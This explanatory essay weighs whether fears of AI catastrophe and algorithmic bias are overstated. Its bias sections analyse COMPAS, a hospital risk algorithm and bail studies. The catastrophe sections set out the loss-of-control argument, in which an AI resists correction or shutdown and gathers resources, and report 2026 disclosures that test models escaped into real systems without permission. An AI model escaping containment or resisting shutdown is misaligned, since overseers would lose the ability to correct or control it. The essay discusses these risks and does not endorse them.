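# Are concerns about AI catastrophe and algorithmic bias overstated?

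## The two worries and what "overstated" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) broadly covers computer systems that do work people associate with human judgement, such as recognising a face, ranking job applicants or writing software. Two worries about these systems recur in public debate. One is that automated decisions treat some groups unfairly. The other is that AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Each worry has critics who call it overstated, but that word can mean at least six things, and evidence that settles whether a worry is overstated in one sense may have no bearing on another.

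### When an automated decision disadvantages a group

Banks, courts, employers and police forces use software to score and sort people. Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an automated system treats different groups of people, or in how well it works for them. A program is biased, rather than just inaccurate, when its mistakes fall mainly on some groups, such as women or people with darker skin.

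A few cases made the idea familiar outside universities. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that a score US courts used to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants. The company that sold the score disputed this. Two years later the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis products and found that their performance varied with gender and skin tone. A recruiting algorithm at Amazon penalised women. Police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software misidentified him.

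Algorithmic bias can arise without anyone intending it. A system learns patterns from past records, which may leave a group out, measure it badly or reflect the prejudices of whoever labelled them. Training can make this worse because it usually rewards accuracy across the whole population. If a group makes up 5% of the records, and a system is right 70% of the time about that group and 98% of the time about everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 96.6%, high enough that the problem is easy to miss. Bias can also enter later, when an agency uses a tool on people or for a purpose its makers never had in mind.

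Even after finding a difference between groups, people disagree about whether it is unfair and whether a measure of fairness can capture the harm at all.

### Two routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or societal breakdown. It includes existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. An engineered plague that killed a fifth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover. The harm would be existential if people survived but could never again decide their own affairs.

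Writers on the subject often blur these distinctions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found this both among people who give the warnings and among people who reject them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who criticises the focus on extinction, does the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Readers who meet the word "catastrophe" should check which outcome the speaker means.

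Swoboda and colleagues sort the scenarios into two routes. The misuse route, which also includes accidents, involves weapons. Somebody who wants to kill on a very large scale needs knowledge, materials and skill, and AI could supply much of the knowledge. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system for designing medicines could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, might give a novice step-by-step help with a pathogen, and gene synthesis is getting cheaper and easier to buy. These scenarios don't require an AI that has its own goals or is smarter than a person.

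The loss-of-control route does need goals. It starts from a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, and it usually ends with a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat.
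- Some subgoals help with almost any goal. A system that stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged is more likely to reach it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.
- A system that can improve its own intelligence might become better at improving itself, and so pull far ahead of people in a short time. Irving John Good introduced this idea in 1965.
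- When people notice that the system is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or shut it down, its subgoals give it reason to resist.
- By then it may be able to foresee and defeat whatever they try.

None of these steps requires malice. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that an unrestrained system devoted to hard problems and huge engineering projects would industrialise the planet until people could not live on it, according to Wright (2026) in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*.

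Many of those who warn of catastrophe have both routes in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, told Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, that even without a bad actor a system might arrive at subgoals that gave it a motive to remove people. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) summarises the public warnings of Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They range from the making of bioweapons to a superintelligence that wipes out humanity. The distinction still matters because a good objection to one route can leave the other unanswered. For example, showing that no machine will ever want anything would not rule out terrorists using a capable AI assistant to do harm.

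### Who is worried, and about what

AI safety researchers study how to keep very capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm or escaping human control. Many of them work inside the companies that build those systems. AI ethics researchers study the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Other people dismiss one worry or both. Jerry Kaplan, whom Lehmann interviewed for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), thinks the "doomers" (slang for people who expect AI to destroy humanity) are mistaken and that the real risks lie elsewhere.

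Many ethics researchers think that the world takes bias too lightly and extinction too seriously, so the debate does not divide into one side alarmed about AI and another relaxed about it. Gebru, co-author of the 2018 study of face-analysis products, is a leading critic of the AI industry, and in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) she called claims of existential risk overblown. Some scholars in her field go further and say that the term "algorithmic bias" itself understates the problem, because it makes discrimination sound like a technical accident and leaves out surveillance, the loss of rights and who holds power.

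People who agree that the extinction worry is overstated also disagree about what to do. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports Gebru's objection that AI companies lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. According to Wright, the US and Chinese governments flatly dismissed the warnings when the heads of several AI companies backed a slowdown in September 2026. Gebru wants firmer legal control of the companies now, which a government that dismisses the warnings may not want.

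### Six claims under one word

A person who calls a worry overstated may be making any of the claims in this table, or several at once.

| Claim | What it might mean for algorithmic bias | What it might mean for AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is lower | Few systems in use disadvantage a group | Extinction within ten years is much less likely than one in ten |
| The harm is smaller | The gap between groups is slight, or human decision-makers do worse | AI may cause disasters, but humanity would survive them |
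| It is further off | Rarely at issue, since the systems are already in use | Superintelligence is many decades away |
| The evidence is weaker | The audit used poor data or the wrong comparison | Nobody can show where the figures come from |
| The problem is misdescribed | The trouble lies in using such a system at all, whatever its error rates | The trouble lies with careless companies, not wilful machines |
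| It gets too much attention | Bias audits use up effort that other harms need | Talk of extinction crowds out fraud, surveillance and discrimination |

A claim about probability can be checked only if it states an outcome and a period. A 10% chance of disaster means little without a date, because if the yearly chance never changed, 10% over one decade would amount to about 1% a year and about 27% over thirty years. For bias, auditors can sample systems in use and count how many disadvantage a group. One notorious case shows that bias happens but not how often. Extinction has no such record, so forecasts of it have to be judged by the soundness of each step in the argument, the past accuracy of the forecasters and any early signs of the behaviour they predict.

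Sensible people end up so far apart partly because the probabilities of successive steps multiply, so moderate disagreements about each step can become a large disagreement about the total. If catastrophe through loss of control requires five things to happen, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 8%. With 90% at each step, it is about 59%. This calculation covers only loss of control, so a complete estimate would have to add the chance of catastrophe through misuse or some path nobody has listed.

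The size of a harm is separate from its likelihood. With bias, the size depends on how large the gap between groups is, how many people the system judges, and what they lose by a wrong decision, which can range from seeing an advertisement to their liberty. It also depends on the alternative, because the official whom the software replaced may have been worse. With catastrophe, the dispute is often about whether it would kill very many people or everyone. Knowledge of epidemics, war and how societies recover from disaster is more relevant to that question than knowledge of computing.

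Evidence about timing comes from how fast AI abilities grow and how fast the technology spreads from the laboratory into ordinary use, which is called diffusion. A critic who says "not for fifty years" may accept the whole argument for catastrophe except its urgency. That critic should still want somebody to work on the problem now, unless work done this early would be useless.

The claim that the evidence is weak is the one readers most easily mistake for another. A figure with no basis may still be right, and showing that an estimate of 10% is baseless does not give good grounds for believing 0.1%. Thin evidence means that nobody should be confident in either direction. To test whether the evidence is weak, one asks how a forecaster reached the number, or how an auditor chose the records and the comparison, and whether a second person using the same method would get a similar answer.

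Misdescription concerns what caused an incident and who is responsible for it. One account might say that an AI system escaped its makers' control, and another that a company failed to secure it. Logs, contracts and testimony about who made which decisions can help readers choose between the two accounts. But such evidence can't fully settle the dispute, because which cause deserves the blame is partly a moral question.

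Whether a worry gets too much attention depends on what else needs attention. The feared harm could be exactly as likely and as grave as people warn and still get too much, if other problems were worse or easier to solve. Equally, a remote chance of extinction might deserve more attention than it gets. The familiar form of the complaint about too much attention is the distraction argument, that talk of AI extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI does now. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems. These are claims about cause and effect, and whether AI could kill everyone has no bearing on them. Testing them takes counts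 of news coverage, funding and legislation, together with some way of telling whether one subject gained at the other's expense.

Speakers seldom separate these meanings of "overstated", though each needs its own reply. In 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the newspaper El País that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that concentrating on it drew focus away from things that matter now. "Unlikely" concerns probability, "speculative" concerns evidence, and her point about focus concerns attention. She also doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which is an objection to one step of the loss-of-control argument.

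### The dispute of September 2026

The claims became hard to separate in the autumn of 2026. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed, within roughly a week of one another, that models under test had escaped and got into real computer systems without permission, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts. In OpenAI's case, the system belonged to Hugging Face, a data platform for AI developers. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards.

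On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake, and said that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

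Coxon's main claim was about what AI developers believe. He gave no probability of extinction in the thread, although a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), attributed one to him. The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Less than two hours after Coxon's post, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

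Hinton's endorsement spread furthest. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes him calling Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September. But in the same interview, 凤凰网 reports, Hinton said that nobody knows how to produce a sensible estimate, though he thought it silly to put the chance at only 1%. He had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, and later in 10 to 20, but now thought it might be ten years away or less. Hinton was firmer about the timing and the seriousness of the risk than about any percentage.

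Other researchers backed Coxon, but they did not all make the same claim, and most did not say that the chance of extinction was one in ten. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself, which is a claim about the state of the defences. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his own probability of literal extinction, but saw a number of ways AI could go badly. According to Wright, Bilal Chughtai, who had just left Google DeepMind, warned of "permanent disempowerment or death", a broader outcome than the one in Hubinger's figure. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

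The objectors were at least as varied:

- The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the probability and the date. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects extinction by 2030 and says nobody has shown how it would come about, while accepting that AI already does harm, carries many real risks and will presumably become superintelligent one day.
- The science writer Philip Ball attacked the evidence and the description. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks Coxon and Hubinger sincere but finds no visible basis for Hubinger's number, and regards talk of AI "going rogue" as a way of misplacing responsibility; his later essay says outright that the real quarrel is over framing and not over probabilities.
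- Gebru, in the Democracy Now! interview of 1 October, objected to the description and to where attention goes, since in her account company heads advertise all-powerful machines instead of discussing faulty and unreliable ones.
- The columnist Natasha Lennard made the attention claim almost alone: the choice between apocalypse and redemption, writes Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asks people to ignore data centres and AI in war while executives grow rich.
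- Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went for the evidence, saying of Hinton's figure that it rested on neither science nor research.

Hinton replied to Huang in an interview that 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reported in October, putting the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% over the next few decades. If the risk were steady, that would be lower than Hubinger's estimate, because three decades at 10% each come to 27%. But Hinton said he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Hinton left Huang's complaint about the number largely unanswered, since he had already conceded in September that nobody knows how to work it out. He was arguing instead that people can have good reason to act on a danger before anyone can measure it.

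## Measuring whether a scoring system is unfair

Software that scores people leaves a record, so an auditor can compare its predictions with what later happened. The most sweeping dismissal of algorithmic bias is that there is none to find. In a 2020 opinion article, Pedro Domingos, a retired professor of computer science, wrote that decisions were passing from biased humans to algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias". He argued that the formulas contain nothing about race, gender or class, so they can no more be racist or sexist than y = ax + b can. On this view, "debiasing" an algorithm means adding bias to it.

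In *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, the statistician Andrew Gelman thinks Domingos makes part of an important point. Gelman agrees that bias depends on the setting, since the same number can favour a group in one use and count against it in another, and that a clumsy correction can make things worse. But he argues that if x is biased, then ax + b is biased too, and that people choose what to feed into the formula and how to build it.

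Some commenters on Gelman's post defended Domingos by separating the bare instructions ("multiply by a, then add b") from the working system, which includes the data. This makes his claim true but trivial, because a court or a bank uses the whole system. Another commenter mentioned software that the University of Texas had used to evaluate applicants for doctorates. It sorted their colleges into "elite", "good" and "other", based on a survey of the university's own computer scientists. Applicants from the "other" colleges were at a disadvantage even if the software did its arithmetic correctly.

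Bias can enter through flawed records, as when heavier policing of one district leads to more arrests of its residents for the same offences. It can also enter through the choice of what to predict, because somebody has to turn a vague aim, such as finding the sickest patients, into a number that software can learn to predict, and that number may misrepresent one group. Finally, somebody has to decide how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. Moving that threshold changes how many people in each group are misclassified, even though the scores stay the same.

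### Predicting cost when the aim was to find illness

The clearest evidence on the choice of target comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to help pick the patients. The industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely examine them, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one widely used algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later records.

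"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for extra care, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The study compared each score with the patient's health in the year it covered, using diagnoses, laboratory tests and measurements such as blood pressure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function, than white patients with the same score.

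The software did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict the following year's medical costs, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that mistrust and doctors' attitudes reduce the care Black patients receive. Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs, so an auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have passed the algorithm. In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

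The most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This requires knowing how ill everyone turned out to be. When they instead trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, leaving out race, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The group selected by predicting chronic conditions accounted for less of the total cost than the group selected by predicting cost (12.1% compared with 16.5%), but more of the chronic illness (14.8% compared with 10.5%).

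The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers developed a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The software now predicted something closer to what the hospitals wanted to know, and nobody had adjusted the scores by race. This is hard to reconcile with Domingos's claim that debiasing means adding bias.

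### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, the scoring system in the 2016 ProPublica case, rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (later renamed Equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whether to release people before trial.

The journalists set out their method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these to criminal records by name and date of birth, and in a sample of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. For the main comparison they treated every medium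 or high score as a flag. These are the results for the 6,150 Black and white defendants with enough follow-up:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
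| Share of flags that were correct | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but were flagged as high risk, which was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool failed to flag. ProPublica concluded from these rates that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged, while among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to be missed.

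Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the charge. The company's defence starts from the last row of the table, which shows that about six in ten flagged people reoffended, whether they were Black or white. Statisticians call this similarity predictive parity. It is closely related to calibration, which means that people with the same risk score have the same chance of the predicted event, whichever group they belong to.

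In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel tested calibration on ProPublica's data, using 5,278 Black and white defendants. Among those with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants reoffended. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. Among white defendants, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend 69% of the time. Among Black defendants, the figure was 70%, and guessing would give 50%. Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction.

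Their criticisms of ProPublica's methods had more mixed success. Flores and colleagues were right that a higher average score for one group is not itself evidence of bias, and that ProPublica had read too much into a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance in a sample of more than 10,000. They also complained that Northpointe designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. But Broward County was using them that way, so the complaint applies to the county at least as much as to the journalists. They also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. When ProPublica flagged only the high scores, though, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This narrowed the gap in percentage points but raised the ratio between the two rates from about two to about three.

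Northpointe also questioned the quality of the data, pointing out that COMPAS looked less accurate in one of the samples. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends that sample by saying that the statistical method used with it accounts for people with a shorter follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important error in the two-year data. ProPublica had kept recently scored people who reoffended but dropped equally recent ones who had not. This inflates the reoffending rate and the share of flagged people who reoffended, but it barely affects the false positive rates, because those depend only on people who did not reoffend.

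### Why both sides could be right

The two sides agreed on most of the numbers. They were dividing the same mistakes by different totals. Northpointe asked what share of flagged people did not reoffend, and ProPublica asked what share of people who did not reoffend got a flag. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects them:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

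- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted event really happens. Here that means the share who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, so 1−FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1−FNR) × pN of them. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1−PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by (1−p)N, the number who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

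Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Total flags, of which 60% are correct | 500 | 300 |
| People wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
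| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

A person who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a flag in group A as in group B. Yet a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. The whole difference comes from the base rates. Group A has more reoffenders, so it has more correct flags and more false ones, and the false flags are spread over fewer people who won't reoffend.

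Closing the gap would make the groups unequal in some other way. To lower the share of group A's non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged to 17% while keeping 60% of the group's flags correct, the tool would have to miss about 74% of its reoffenders instead of 40%. Alternatively, the tool could raise group B's rate to 40% by wrongly flagging 280 people instead of 120. Then only 39% of group B's flags would be correct, against 60% of group A's, and a judge who knew this would have good reason to take group B's flags less seriously.

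The base rates in the Broward data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have had both equally reliable flags and equal error rates of both kinds. But the gap in false positive rates could have been smaller than the one ProPublica found, where the Black rate was 1.9 times the white one. When the table's figures are put into the equation, the difference in base rates contributes a factor of about 1.6. COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, which contributes a factor of about 1.4, while the slightly greater reliability of Black defendants' flags lowers the ratio a little. The difference in the share of reoffenders flagged depends on where the cut-off falls among each group's scores, and people choose the cut-off. Chouldechova calculates that matching the white false positive rate while keeping flags equally reliable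 would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. In some cases she would prefer to let the reliability of flags differ, such as by setting a separate cut-off for each group.

Doing without a cut-off does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that are themselves probabilities, and asked for three things at once:

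- Among people given any particular score, that fraction should reoffend, in each group separately.
- People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. To see why, let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = py + (1−p)x, which rearranges to p(1−y) = (1−p)x. Two groups with different values of p can both satisfy this only if x is 0 and y is 1, so the tool never makes a mistake. They also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.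 The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it also covers risk estimates made by human judges.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves

A scoring system usually cannot satisfy both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, but this is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both. The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that fairness does not require equal false positive rates. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip must leave out anyone over six feet tall, but know only the length of each person's stride. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall, and the organisers use one cut-off for everybody. They wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who would fit and 40 of the 80 men who would fit. The false positive rate is therefore 20% for women and 50% for men, even though men and women face the same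 standard.

To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women and admit men with the same stride. Courts would likewise have to detain some white defendants and release Black defendants with the same estimated risk. Long argues that a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of each person who might suffer a mistake, by setting the right threshold and applying it to everyone. If officials instead gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest, he adds, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, making the cash harder for them to get. Long concludes only that COMPAS's false positive rates are the wrong evidence that courts use it unfairly, not that courts use it fairly.

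Another philosopher, Brian Hedden, reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by imagining people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor bets on heads whenever the marked chance is above 50%. It is hard to imagine a fairer method. Suppose one room has ten coins marked 80% and ten marked 20%, while the other has ten marked 60% and ten marked 40%. On average, half the coins in each room land heads, but the predictor wrongly bets on heads for 20% of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40% in the second. Hedden infers that unequal error rates cannot be unfair in themselves. Of the statistical tests he examined, he concluded that only calibration within groups might be a requirement of fairness.

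The legal scholar Deborah Hellman partly defends the other side. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She compares the ratio of false alarms to misses in each group, because a decision-maker who accepts more false alarms to avoid a miss in one group than in another may be weighing the groups' interests differently. On her account, unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness but do not establish it. In the Broward figures, there were about three false alarms for every two misses among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. In the worked example, each group has as many false alarms as misses, so a large gap in false positive rates can exist without this warning sign.

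Long and Hedden give good reasons to think that unequal error rates are not wrong in themselves, but they can still be evidence of unfairness. We don't know defendants' true chances of reoffending, as we know the chances of the labelled coins in Hedden's example. A score can be calibrated but still crude, for example if a lender judges everyone in a poor neighbourhood by their postcode. If half the residents have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 30% chance, a score of 60% for all of them is perfectly calibrated. If the lender requires 70%, it will refuse everybody, including many who would have repaid, even though checking their incomes might have distinguished the two halves. A calibration test would not reveal this problem, but a high rate of wrongful refusals would. The remedy in such a case is to collect better information about the group, which reduces mistakes without holding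 anybody to a different standard.

### What a measured gap does and does not prove

When flagged people get heavier penalties, a gap in false positive rates means that people who do not reoffend are punished more, on average, in one group than in the other. Chouldechova shows that if everyone flagged gets one fixed penalty and everyone else a lighter one, this average difference equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a COMPAS flag meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend about six more days there on average than white defendants who did not. The difference would exist even if nobody intended it and every score was calibrated.

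The same gap does not prove that the tool overestimates the risk of Black defendants. To check that, an auditor has to compare people with the same score. By this comparison, COMPAS shows little racial bias but does show bias against women. According to ProPublica, 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a high score overstated a woman's risk relative to a man's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. The county's use of COMPAS therefore disadvantaged women by the standard that the tool's defenders prefer.

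A gap between groups does not prove that race itself influenced the score, because the groups may differ in other ways. Chouldechova found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high, so those differences explain only part of the gap. The remaining gap does not measure discrimination, because Black and white defendants who match on those factors may still reoffend at different rates.

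All these calculations treat a new arrest as a new offence. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people in the "did not reoffend" rows may have reoffended without being caught. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the base rates of 51% and 39% partly measure policing. COMPAS would then be calibrated for arrests, as the hospital algorithm was for costs, and comparing scores with arrests could not reveal the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues could check costs against diagnoses and blood tests, but nobody has a comparable second record of the crimes that police did not solve.

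## Comparing an algorithm's bias with human bias and checking whether it has been fixed

Many people accept that algorithms can be biased and still think the worry is overstated. David Moschella takes this view in *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, part of "Defending Digital", a series from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, that answers criticisms of the technology industry. He says biased systems undeniably exist, but argues that people are biased too, so software only has to do better than they do. He adds that developers can correct a biased system, for instance by giving it better data, whereas human prejudice is much harder to change.

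These reasons need different evidence because one can be true without the other. Software may be fairer than a judge even if it never improves. It may also be easy to correct but less fair than a judge until its makers correct it.

In *On AI Ethics and Regulation*, the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas responds to concerns about algorithmic bias by asking "Compared to what?" He cites a 2019 Berkeley study in which mortgage lenders who met borrowers face to face discriminated more than algorithms did. But the result had changed by the time the economists published a version in 2022. In that version, Black and Latino borrowers paid more than white borrowers of equal risk, and on one large class of mortgages the gap was about as wide at online lenders as at others. Online lenders had a narrower gap only on some government-insured loans.

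### Judges against a simulated algorithm

Researchers have compared people and algorithms most carefully in bail decisions. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what terms. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan says that different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, found that judges were 3.6 percentage points more likely to demand money bail from Black defendants than from white ones. Because this gap could have causes other than bias, they also looked at borderline defendants whom judges had released. Among them, white defendants reoffended more often than Black defendants, which suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard.

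In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three colleagues asked whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. They had records of about 758,000 such decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013, and trained a model to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Nobody knows what the defendants in jail would have done if judges had released them, so an algorithm that proposes releasing them can look good simply because nobody can check its predictions about them.

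Their main way around this relied on the fact that cases reach judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. They used the algorithm to choose which of these people to jail, riskiest first, until the number jailed matched a strict judge's. Then they compared how many of the rest had missed court with the strict judge's record. Because the algorithm only moved people from release to jail, the researchers didn't have to guess how anyone in jail would have behaved.

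In a simulation covering all the cases, the algorithm cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people as the judges did, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. The judges did worse partly because they misjudged the most dangerous cases. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, a US government summary of the research, judges released about half of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%. People in that group missed court 3.6 times as often as the overall study population.

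The algorithm reduced racial disparity only when the researchers added a requirement to do so. The model did not use race, yet when it selected the riskiest people for jail, about 60% of those in jail were Black, compared with 57% under the judges. When the researchers required it to jail the same share of each racial group, the Black share fell to 49%, with almost no loss of accuracy, and the model still cut missed court dates by 23%.

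### What judges did with real scores

In the simulation the algorithm made the decisions, but in real courts judges are given a score and decide how to use it. Kentucky had used some kind of bail scoring since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, in the hope of jailing fewer people. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. But when the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the reform over a longer period, she found only a small rise in the share of defendants who actually got out of jail before trial, and this faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences went up slightly. The scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she had allowed for different trends across the state.

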